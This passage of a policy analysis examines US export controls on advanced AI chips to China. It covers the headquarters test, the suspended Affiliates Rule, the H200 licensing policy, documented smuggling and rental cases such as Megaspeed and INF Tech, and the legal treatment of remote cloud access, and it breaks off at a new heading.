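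In a note on Mondaq, a law firm advised companies that had treated the non-enforcement policy as a general relaxation to review their recent sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security settled the matter for future sales in its November 2026 rule, in which it formally repealed the worldwide requirement and restated that chips for companies with a D:5 headquarters or ultimate parent need a license. It called its new control on cloud customers a "logical extension" of the headquarters requirement.

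### What counts as a headquarters or a parent

BIS has given sellers little help with the two terms on which the test depends, "headquartered" and "ultimate parent company". The EAR puts terms it defines, such as "knowledge" and "production", in quotation marks. These two have neither quotation marks nor a definition in BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, the section that first contained the test. The May 2026 guidance does not define them either. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, tells sellers to investigate a customer's corporate structure and the location of its headquarters, but sellers still have to decide how the two terms apply to what they find.

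The ordinary meanings of "headquarters" and "ultimate parent" are enough to decide many cases. A headquarters is the place from which managers run a company, and an ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain that controls the rest. A Chinese internet group that runs its business from Beijing or Shenzhen meets the test even if its holding company is in the Cayman Islands, because the test does not depend on where a company is incorporated. Variable interest entities escape the 50 percent test but not this one, because the licensed business has its own headquarters in China.

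On a plain reading, the test also covers some companies that few people think of as Chinese. Volvo Cars has its headquarters in Gothenburg, but Geely Holding of Hangzhou owns most of its shares, so a seller would need a license to supply Volvo with advanced AI chips for a data center in Sweden.

The headquarters test is harder to apply to joint ventures. If BIS listed Orchid Holdings, the Affiliates Rule would cover Palm Data, the half-owned Malaysian company in the Orchid group. But a parent usually means a company that controls its subsidiary, and when ownership is split evenly, neither owner can outvote the other. Palm Data may therefore have no ultimate parent in China.

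The standards for reviewing license applications come closest to an official answer. BIS presumes approval for companies headquartered in the United States or a close partner country, unless a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country owns a majority of them, so a half share does not block the presumption. That wording suggests that BIS had majority ownership in mind, but it governs how BIS treats an application and does not decide who needs to apply. Malaysia is also outside the partner groups, so the presumption would not help Palm Data.

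A minority owner can be a parent if it has control, but outsiders may find control difficult to judge. In April 2025 the board of Pirelli, the Italian tire maker, decided that Sinochem, a Chinese state company with 37 percent of the shares, no longer controlled it. The Italian government had earlier restricted Sinochem's influence, but Sinochem's representatives on the board disagreed with the decision. A chip distributor is unlikely to judge such a question better than the company's own directors. Nexperia presents the opposite problem, because Wingtech owns all its shares but a Dutch court has taken away Wingtech's votes. A careful seller would apply for a license in both cases.

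The sellers' risk may also have grown since 2023. The original test applied only when the seller had "knowledge" that the chips were for such a company. BIS later moved the test for the most powerful chips into the controls based on item and destination, which generally apply regardless of what the seller knew. A distributor that honestly fails to notice that a buyer has a Chinese parent would then be liable for shipping without a license.

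A company could also move its headquarters. Manus, which makes an AI agent, began in China and moved to Singapore in 2025, cutting most of its staff in China. Meta agreed to buy the company that December, and in January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export controls. Neither the regulation nor the May 2026 guidance sets a standard for deciding whether a move is genuine, such as where the directors meet or how many engineers have left. A company that moves its managers and top holding company to Singapore would seem to fall outside the test, even if it keeps the same founders and customers.

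Moving is expensive, though, and the Manus case suggests that Beijing may try to stop companies whose technology it values from leaving. Any unit that stays behind is itself still headquartered in China. BIS has also added Singapore to the countries where nearly every buyer needs a license, so a company that moves there now needs one too, but its application doesn't face the presumption of denial that comes with a Chinese parent.

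### The headquarters test and ownership counting

Both devices extend a restriction to companies that BIS has never named, but they cover different companies and goods.

| | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule (suspended) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country | Listed parties own at least 50 percent of the company |
| Whether anyone must have done wrong | No | Not the affiliate, but BIS must have had grounds to list an owner |
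| Goods covered | Advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some related items | Whatever the owner's entry covers, often everything subject to the EAR |
| How a company could fall outside it | Move its headquarters, or pass to a parent in another country | Reduce the listed parties' share to below 50 percent |

The headquarters test covers far more Chinese companies than the ownership rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Affiliates Rule* notes that the ownership rule applies only downward, so under that rule, listing Orchid Cloud would leave its sister, Orchid Singapore, free to buy AI servers. The headquarters test covers Orchid Singapore whether or not BIS lists anyone, because the group's ultimate parent is in Beijing. Sellers also don't have to add up ownership percentages under this test, since two listed owners with 30 and 25 percent make no difference unless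 one of them is the parent.

The ownership rule covers some companies that the headquarters test misses. BIS lists many firms in places such as Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, usually for passing goods to Russia or Iran, and their subsidiaries don't have a parent in a D:5 country. The ownership rule also applies to ordinary goods such as staplers and pumps, while the headquarters test applies to a short list of items that BIS considers most important for AI. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to that list.

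A company can escape the ownership rule if slightly more than half of it is sold to a friendly outsider, but the sale would take it outside the headquarters test only if control really passed to a new parent abroad. An old owner that kept control through special shares or a side agreement would arguably still be the parent. The undefined terms help BIS because companies cannot structure a sale around a threshold that BIS has not set, but they also leave honest sellers without a clear threshold to follow.

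Neither the Affiliates Rule nor the headquarters test covers Chinese subsidiaries in the United States. The first exempts companies incorporated there, and the second applies only to destinations outside the country. BIS explained in its 2023 answers that shipments into the United States are neither exports nor reexports. The headquarters test therefore does not require a license for a Chinese group to install advanced chips in a Virginia data center.

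The headquarters test differs most from the Huawei listings in its justification. In 2019 BIS began with an indictment and inferred that companies tied to Huawei were a risk. The headquarters test applies without any accusation, so a Chinese hospital group and a military supplier need the same license. A business with no military connection can fairly object that it has done nothing to deserve this. But export controls have long restricted sales to whole countries without accusing each buyer, and the test extends that practice to companies' foreign subsidiaries. This makes it easier to defend than the ownership rule for restricting AI chips, but a poor model for ordinary goods, because it would cut off every Chinese-owned factory and shop abroad.

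This separate origin is also why suspending the Affiliates Rule did not affect the test. The suspension reverses only the changes that BIS made in September 2025. BIS's extension lists the five parts of the EAR where those changes appear. Part 742, where BIS put the test for the most powerful chips in January 2025, is not among them. Part 744, which contains the test for less powerful chips, is on the list, but that test dates from 2023. BIS issued its May 2026 guidance during the suspension, which leaves little doubt that it considers the test still in force.

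### The H200 and the January 2026 policy

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. In January, BIS began reviewing sales of the H200 and comparable chips, such as AMD's MI325X, to some buyers there case by case instead of presuming denial. But it kept the presumption of denial for companies outside China that have a Chinese parent (Federal Register, 2026).

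Orchid Cloud, in Beijing, can apply for H200s and have its application considered on the merits, but its sister company in Singapore would probably be refused the same chip. BIS did not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the policy carried out a presidential decision about sales to China, and no one had decided what to do about subsidiaries elsewhere. As a result, a Chinese group that wants H200s has a better chance of getting a license if it puts them in China, even though the controls were originally meant to keep them out of the country.

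Besides protecting American customers' deliveries, the exporter must meet a limit on volume:

computing power sent to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × computing power sold to US customers

Both sides of the formula add up the total processing performance of all chips of the same model since it first went on sale in the United States. If American customers have bought 600,000 H200s, exports to China can reach 300,000. The allowance grows with each American sale, so it is largest for older chips that have sold well. The laboratory that checks each shipment can test a sample instead of every chip.

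Several conditions concern people who would use the chips over a network, ten months before BIS wrote a general rule on remote access:

- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers that are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or have an ultimate parent with headquarters there.
- Military users and companies on the Entity List may not have remote access to the chips, and the buyer must describe how it will screen its customers to prevent this.
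- A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass the weights of a model trained on them, meaning the numbers that store what the model has learned, to a user that the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

An ordinary Chinese AI company can therefore rent H200s from a Chinese cloud provider as long as the license application names the company. The conditions rely mainly on disclosure, and their weakness is that an American exporter has to certify what a customer in China will do after delivery. BIS reserved the right to check the certifications by any method it chooses, but it has little power to inspect a data center in Shenzhen or see who has logged in.

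Little is publicly known about the policy's effects because American law keeps license applications confidential. In late February 2026, six weeks after the rule took effect, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for customers in China. Nvidia had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Chinese officials had been discouraging companies from relying on Nvidia, so a shortage of American licenses only partly explained the slow start.

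By November the concern had shifted to which buyers were getting approval. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reported that an investigation of two approved buyers had found empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned Chinese military suppliers. If the findings are accurate, the screening failed at its easiest step, since a licensing officer can check a buyer's address before approving a sale. A license application at least gives the government the buyer's name. Officials had no such chance to check the buyer when, before November 2026, a seller needed no license to supply a customer in Malaysia or Singapore that it believed had no Chinese parent.

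## How AI developers get restricted chips through subsidiaries, resellers and rented data centers

Chinese AI developers have obtained computing power from restricted American chips in three main ways. They can buy the chips through their own overseas subsidiaries, take delivery from resellers or shell companies that bought them first, or rent time on chips owned by unrelated data center companies. American law restricted these routes at very different times. The table shows when the most powerful chips began to require a license if the buyer was in a country such as Singapore or Indonesia.

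| How the developer gets computing power | Who owns the chips | Where the chips run | License needed since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its overseas subsidiary buys them | The developer's group | Outside China | November 2023 |
| A reseller or shell company passes them on | The developer, or a Chinese company that serves it | China | October 2022 |
| An unrelated company buys them and rents them out | The unrelated company | Outside China | November 2026 |

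Independent data center companies in the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam needed a license starting in 2023, while those in Indonesia did not need one until 2026.

### Overseas subsidiaries that buy for themselves

Chinese groups could legally buy chips through subsidiaries outside China for 13 months, until the headquarters test took effect in November 2023. Some sellers may have resumed these sales during the later dispute over whether the test still applied.

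There is little public evidence of direct purchases, probably because lawful purchases by subsidiaries do not lead to court cases. Company budgets give a rough idea of demand. The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $6.8 billion that year on AI computing outside China. ByteDance disputed the report, and the figure did not separate chips the company would own from chips it would rent. In the best-documented recent cases, the Chinese group's foreign subsidiary pays for computing power and someone else buys the chips.

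### Resellers and shell companies

Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, which sell servers to data center operators, either directly or through intermediaries (Fortune, 2025). A server can therefore change hands several times before anyone uses it. Since October 2022, it has been illegal to send a server containing restricted chips to China without a license, even if every earlier sale was lawful.

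The largest criminal case concerns Super Micro, a Californian company. In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, whom they accused of leading a $2.5 billion scheme to send Super Micro's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not name Super Micro in the case, according to Fortune (2026).

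Other American cases are much smaller. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida accused four people of sending 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of 10 Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100 chips and one of 50 H200s. The next month the Justice Department announced that a Houston businessman had pleaded guilty over at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that he had exported or tried to export. According to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026), the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations by mid-November 2026, involving chips worth billions of dollars in total.

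In February 2025 Singapore used ordinary fraud law to charge three men with deceiving server suppliers about where the equipment would end up, in transactions worth about $390 million. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said the police had acted on an anonymous tip, with no request from another country. He did not link the servers to any Chinese buyer.

These cases reveal much more about sellers than about AI developers. The clearest allegation about a developer concerns DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models drew worldwide attention in early 2025. In February 2026, an anonymous senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips, which were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official did not say how the company got the chips. If the account is right, someone almost certainly broke the law, because the United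 States had not allowed Blackwell sales to China.

Nvidia long minimized the problem. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Huang admitted, after 11 hours of questioning in Congress, that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Huang says Nvidia did not know. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which could help test that claim.

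### From California to Shanghai by way of Jakarta

In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips from their designer, Nvidia, to their final user, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. INF Tech could not have imported the chips, but it was able to rent the use of them in Jakarta, Indonesia. The company was founded by Qi Yuan, a professor at Fudan University, and develops AI for finance and health.

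Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Inspur, a Chinese server company that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023, owns part of Aivres. In mid-2024 Aivres agreed to sell 32 server racks for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, according to Fudzilla. Each rack holds 72 chips, 2,304 in all. Indosat kept the racks and rented the computing power to INF Tech.

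| Transaction | Who owns the company on the receiving end | Rule that mattered | License needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to Aivres | Inspur, a listed company, owns part of it | A sale within the United States is not an export | No |
| Aivres sells racks to Indosat | A joint venture of a Qatari and a Hong Kong group controls it | The headquarters test | Probably not |
| Indosat rents computing power to INF Tech | Independent start-up in Shanghai | None, because the chips stayed in Jakarta | No |

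Inspur's listing had no effect on Nvidia's sale, even though Inspur's stake in Aivres was public. The Affiliates Rule would not have affected the sale either, because Aivres is an American company.

Under the headquarters test, whether Aivres needed a license to sell the racks to Indosat depended on which company was Indosat's ultimate parent. Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong each own half of the holding company that controls Indosat. If CK Hutchison were the ultimate parent, Aivres would have needed a license, because BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. But Ooredoo counts Indosat as a subsidiary in its accounts, which is a good reason to place the ultimate parent in Qatar, and the test does not apply to Qatari groups.

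The restriction did not cover INF Tech's remote use of the racks in Indosat's Jakarta data center, because BIS was regulating the movement of chips and only data moved once the racks were there. INF Tech would have needed a license to buy the same racks through its own Jakarta subsidiary, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. Indosat would also have needed a license to send even one rack to Shanghai. The lawyers cited by Tom's Hardware considered the arrangement completely legal.

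Fudzilla reported that Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had found a Chinese customer, INF Tech, to use them, and that representatives of Fudan University had been present during the negotiations. So a Chinese company's demand brought restricted chips to Indonesia, although no Chinese company ever owned them. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, would have required a license for a purchase like Indosat's, whoever the customer was.

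INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military uses and complies with American export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that all its customers from outside Indonesia are subject to the same regulation. Nvidia said that its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products, according to PC Gamer. That evaluation would not have found a violation here, because each company was allowed to have what it received.

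### ByteDance and Tencent

China's largest internet companies have made similar arrangements for many more chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, on plans to use about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. The systems would contain 36,000 chips, more than 15 times as many as INF Tech used, and the hardware would cost over $2.5 billion. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, had contracted through an intermediary for most of the computing power of a data center in Osaka. Datasection, a Japanese company, was equipping the data center with about 15,000 Blackwell chips.

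Neither Malaysia nor Japan was among the countries where every buyer needed a license, so both arrangements were lawful at the time if the data center companies were really independent and kept the chips. The reports describe contracts and plans, which may differ from what the companies installed.

Four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases of hard drives containing training data, the Wall Street Journal reported. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a data center there. Malaysia's trade ministry was still checking the account three months after the trip, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The trip suggests that moving very large amounts of data out of China was harder than finding chips to rent.

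### Megaspeed and Alibaba

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, may count as a data center company or a reseller, depending on whether its servers stayed in Southeast Asia. It was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, and changed its name in March 2023. Swiftdata, another Singapore company, has been its sole owner since November 2023, according to Liang (2026) in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

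Megaspeed became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia within about two years. In October 2025, the New York Times put its purchases at roughly $2 billion, a figure also reported in Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Bloomberg later calculated from Malaysian and Indonesian trade records that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025.

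Megaspeed needed no license for imports into Malaysia if it and its ultimate parent had their headquarters outside China. There is some reason to doubt that they did. Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, cited the Times report when he asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate the company. He wrote that its executives were mostly based in China and that its Singaporean chief executive lived in Shanghai. If they ran it from there, its headquarters was arguably in China, and its purchases of restricted chips needed licenses even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. No official has publicly made that argument.

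Officials have confirmed that they suspect Megaspeed of helping to move chips into China. Part of the evidence is that the hardware it imported did not match the data center capacity it declared, a discrepancy that Bloomberg found and Tom's Hardware described. American officials also found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center, according to Cotton's letter. Neither fact proves diversion, because a company may buy servers before a building is ready for them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

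Nvidia's inspections have not settled whether all of Megaspeed's equipment is where it should be. Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that it was. But *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Bloomberg's finding that a count Nvidia gave American officials was 50,000 chips short. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they held no Megaspeed hardware.

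Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records list Megaspeed as importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that November. Server makers may have been filling earlier orders, but that is a guess. Nvidia has said only that the Commerce Department later allowed it to send parts and replacements.

The Commerce Department began its inquiry in 2024, when it noticed suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department then took the lead, and Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), which reported no known charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia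 as of November 11, 2026. The Singapore police told Reuters in October 2025 that they were investigating possible breaches of domestic law, Cherney reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

Much of Megaspeed's business came from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. Alibaba owns Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore through a Cayman Islands holding company. Apex signed a services agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid up to $474 million in advance that June, according to company documents that Bloomberg reviewed. A source told Reuters that Apex had paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and had received assets as collateral. Radar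 Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) summarizes these reports.

Apex's ultimate parent is in Hangzhou, so a seller would have needed a license to supply it with the chips, but paying Megaspeed for computing power required no license. That distinction is weaker if the collateral included the servers, because a lender that can seize equipment after a default has a stake in it that an ordinary tenant does not. Taking possession of the servers would probably have required a license. Such large refundable deposits also suggest that Alibaba was helping to finance the hardware purchase.

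On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. It did not allege that a diversion had taken place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). The entries are as strict as Huawei's original entry. Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake, said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to challenge the decision.

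With the Affiliates Rule suspended, BIS had to name the related companies individually, as it had with Huawei's affiliates in 2019. Under the rule, listing Swiftdata alone would have covered Megaspeed and any subsidiaries that Megaspeed at least half owned. Apex would have needed its own entry either way, because it belongs to Alibaba. The listing came a year after the last large import in the trade records. It can make spare parts and new servers hard to get, but it does not remove chips from Megaspeed's data centers or prohibit Alibaba from renting them.

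### How many smuggled chips

Estimates of chip smuggling rely on partial evidence. In a June 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used public reporting to estimate how many AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. Their estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000.

A Financial Times investigation in July 2025 found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had been sold in China over three months. Two of the deals described above allow a rough conversion into chips:

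- INF Tech's racks cost about $100 million for 2,304 chips, or $43,000 each.
- Megaspeed's November 2025 imports cost about $787 million for 17,544 chips, or $45,000 each.

At $45,000 each, $1 billion buys about 22,000 chips, or nearly 90,000 a year at the same pace. The true number could be lower because buyers in China pay more than the normal price, or higher because the Financial Times counted only the sales it could find. If prosecutors prove the full $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case, that scheme would equal about 55,000 chips at this price.

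Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, published a larger estimate in 2026. It compared evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain with evidence of resale inside China. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch's figure has largely replaced the 2025 estimate because it includes the year in which Blackwell chips became widely available. The increase is smaller than it looks because Epoch measures computing power over several years, while Grunewald and Fist counted chips in one year. A Blackwell chip has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so 660,000 H100s would be about 260,000 Blackwells. Within Epoch's range, the true total could be less than half the median or more than double it.

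### How many rented chips

Renting computing power is legal, but companies have little reason to publicize it, so the best available figure is the sum of the known deals.

| Renter | Data center company and place | Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 (planned) |
| Tencent | Datasection, Osaka | Most of 15,000 |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | 2,300 |
| Alibaba | Megaspeed, Southeast Asia | Unknown share of perhaps 100,000 |

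The figure for Megaspeed is approximate. It divides the company's $4.6 billion in imports by $45,000 per chip, but some of the hardware was older and cheaper, and some of the money may have paid for other equipment. The deals total about 53,000 chips without Megaspeed and about 155,000 if all of its hardware is counted. They became public between late 2025 and late 2026, and smaller or better-hidden deals would raise the total.

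The money involved is a less reliable measure. Reuters reviewed internal records of about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed computing deals in 2024 and 2025, including agreements with Apex for Blackwell capacity through 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The total combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so the same servers may be counted more than once.

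Adding the estimates for smuggled and rented chips could count some chips twice. If Megaspeed sent some of its servers to China, those chips belong in the smuggling total, and Alibaba could not also have been renting them in Malaysia.

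## Why renting computing power was not an export

BIS concluded in a January 2009 opinion that supplying computing power over a network is a service outside the EAR. Chinese developers could therefore lawfully rent chips that sellers needed a license to send them. BIS took the same view in 2014 and held it until November 2026, even while it tightened its controls on the chips themselves.

### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

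In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing, which let customers store data or run programs on someone else's machines over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

The EAR cover items, which are commodities, software or technology. When a customer rents a server, the commodity stays in the provider's building. The customer may need a program to connect to it, but such programs are often free for anyone to download, and the EAR do not apply to publicly available software. Technology here means know-how, such as manuals or engineers' advice. BIS warned that a provider would be exporting if it sent controlled software or unpublished technical instructions to a customer. But processing a customer's data and returning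 the results is not itself a commodity, software or technology.

BIS also decided that the provider does not export the results, because the customer gets the main benefit of sending them abroad. For an AI developer, the results include the finished model. Under the definition BIS applied, an exporter had to be in the United States, so a foreign customer could not be the exporter either, which seems to leave the results with no exporter. Since the service was outside the EAR, the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

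The one exception was a rule in the EAR that forbids Americans to provide any service without a license if they know it will directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or on missiles in certain countries, including China. BIS said this rule covered cloud computing too. But it applied only if the provider knew about the weapons work, and the company asking for the opinion had explained that it could not see what its customers were running.

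In 2011 BIS considered cloud companies' foreign employees, who might see a customer's controlled data while maintaining the system, and again held that the provider was not the exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found the underlying logic hard to reconcile with normal export concepts. In November 2014 BIS issued what the lawyer DeButts (2014) counted as its third opinion, on programs that customers use online without downloading them. That letter, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), found no export of software, even when a foreign government used, on an American server, encryption software that it might have needed a license to download.

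Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that the rule was odd, because a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it exactly as if it were on a hard drive at home. The objection is stronger for AI chips, because developers want the chips to train models, and they can train the same model on rented chips as on chips they own.

BIS's distinction has some merit, though. Unlike an owner, a renter cannot resell a chip, take it apart to study it or move it to a weapons laboratory, and loses access when the provider ends the contract. This difference matters less for training an AI model than for most uses of a computer, because the developer keeps the model after the rental ends.

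### One chip or ten thousand

Suppose that Orchid Singapore, the overseas subsidiary in the invented Beijing group, wanted to buy a single H100. Under the headquarters test, the seller would need a license, and BIS would presume denial, even though the chip would never enter China.

Now suppose engineers at Orchid Cloud, in Beijing, wanted to use 10,000 H100s. Until November 2026 they could rent the chips from an unrelated Malaysian company that had bought them lawfully, and nobody needed a license for the rental. The engineers could load their own code and data from Beijing, train a model for several months and download it.

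Putting Orchid Cloud on the Entity List would not have changed this, because a listing restricts the supply of items and Orchid Cloud would not have received any. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the list since 2019, had rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips.

The 2009 opinion covered American providers, so a Chinese customer could also rent chips in the United States, such as in a Virginia data center. Reuters reported in August 2024, after reviewing Chinese tender documents, that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through a Chinese intermediary on an Amazon cloud account to use A100 and H100 chips.

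BIS had considered whether renting computing power was an export and published its answer, so this was not an oversight, though members of Congress and journalists usually call it a loophole, as McQue (2026) did for NPR in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. However, BIS had not foreseen that renting would become a practical substitute for buying the most sensitive chips on its list.

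### Identifying cloud customers

BIS proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, much as banks do. The rule would have required providers to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, and to make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report transactions in which a foreign customer might train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The rule would have let the Commerce Department restrict or ban accounts it linked to malicious cyber activity.

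The proposal relied on the president's emergency economic powers, which cover transactions as well as goods, rather than on export control law. It carried out executive orders that Trump signed in January 2021 and Biden in October 2023. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, and the proposal stalled.

The proposed customer-identification rule would have given the government far more information about who was renting American computing power, but a Chinese company that identified itself honestly could usually have gone on renting. The rule would also have done little about the deals in Southeast Asia. Indosat in Jakarta and Aolani Cloud in Malaysia are foreign companies running their own data centers, so they would have had to check customers only if they were reselling an American company's service.

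### Licensing every large data center

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt with foreign data centers by controlling their supply of chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reasoned that training the most advanced models requires large clusters of advanced chips, so the government could influence who trained such models by deciding where the clusters were built. The rule required a license to send the chips to any country. In reviewing applications, BIS would consider how sensitive the destination was, how much computing power was requested and what security measures the buyer accepted.

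BIS sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy fairly freely, and countries under an arms embargo were in effect shut out. Most others faced a national limit of 790 million TPP through 2027, which is enough for about 50,000 H200s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 chips

A buyer could take up to about 1,700 chips a year without a license, and data center companies that met strict security requirements could qualify for larger amounts. Indosat's 2,304 Blackwell chips would have been well over the 1,700-chip limit, so BIS could have asked who was going to use them and made its approval depend on the answer.

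The rule also required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This partly answered the question of results that BIS had left open in 2009, because a model trained abroad could otherwise be sent to China as a file. The requirement would have made little difference to Chinese developers, whose models were mostly smaller and often free to download.

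Companies were to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and friendly governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Many of the objections concerned limits on buyers in India, Switzerland and other countries with no connection to a Chinese developer. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed most of the rule, including its control on weights.

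### The guidance of May 2025

On the day of that announcement, BIS also published guidance on giving others computing power to train AI models. It warned that training a model for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country could help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Anyone who knew that a model would serve such a purpose might need a license in three situations:

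- sending chips to a foreign cloud company that would train the model for the Chinese customer
- changing the use of chips already abroad so that they trained it
- as an American, providing support or services for the training

The guidance treated chips and services together, as the 2009 opinion had in its exception for weapons work. BIS was only explaining existing controls, so a cloud company still needed no license to train a shopping assistant or a general chatbot for a Chinese customer.

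A general model can do military work later, but a license requirement based on knowledge applies only if the provider knows the customer plans this, and few customers would say so. BIS also made a threat that required less proof. It warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had not broken the rules. That gave careful data center companies a reason to ask more questions, but it did not stop ByteDance's plans with Aolani, which became public ten months later.

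### The Remote Access Security Act

Some members of Congress wanted to change the law itself. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version in April 2025 with three other Republicans and two Democrats (U.S. House of Representatives, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, by adding "remote access" alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, as passed in 2026, defines it with four main elements:

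1. A foreign person gets access to an item under American jurisdiction.
2. The access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
3. The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
4. The Commerce Secretary has determined that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

Both the customer and the company providing the access could violate the amended law. The definition covers negligent as well as deliberate access, but the bill would not lower the standard for criminal guilt. The definition also covers any controlled item, so the Commerce Department could apply it to the online software in the 2014 opinion as well as to chips.

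The bill would let the department write rules prohibiting remote access without a license, and every rental would stay legal until it did. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) overstated this by describing the bill itself as prohibiting such access. The text that passed applies to any "foreign person", although Michael Baumgartner, a Republican cosponsor from Washington State, said in the House debate that the definition covered only people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. A future administration could therefore use the bill against renters in friendly countries, though it would first have to find a serious risk.

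The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. It went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill that Senator David McCormick had introduced in December, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* also lists the House bill as in committee. Both bills will expire if they do not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

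### Whether the 2018 law covers a service

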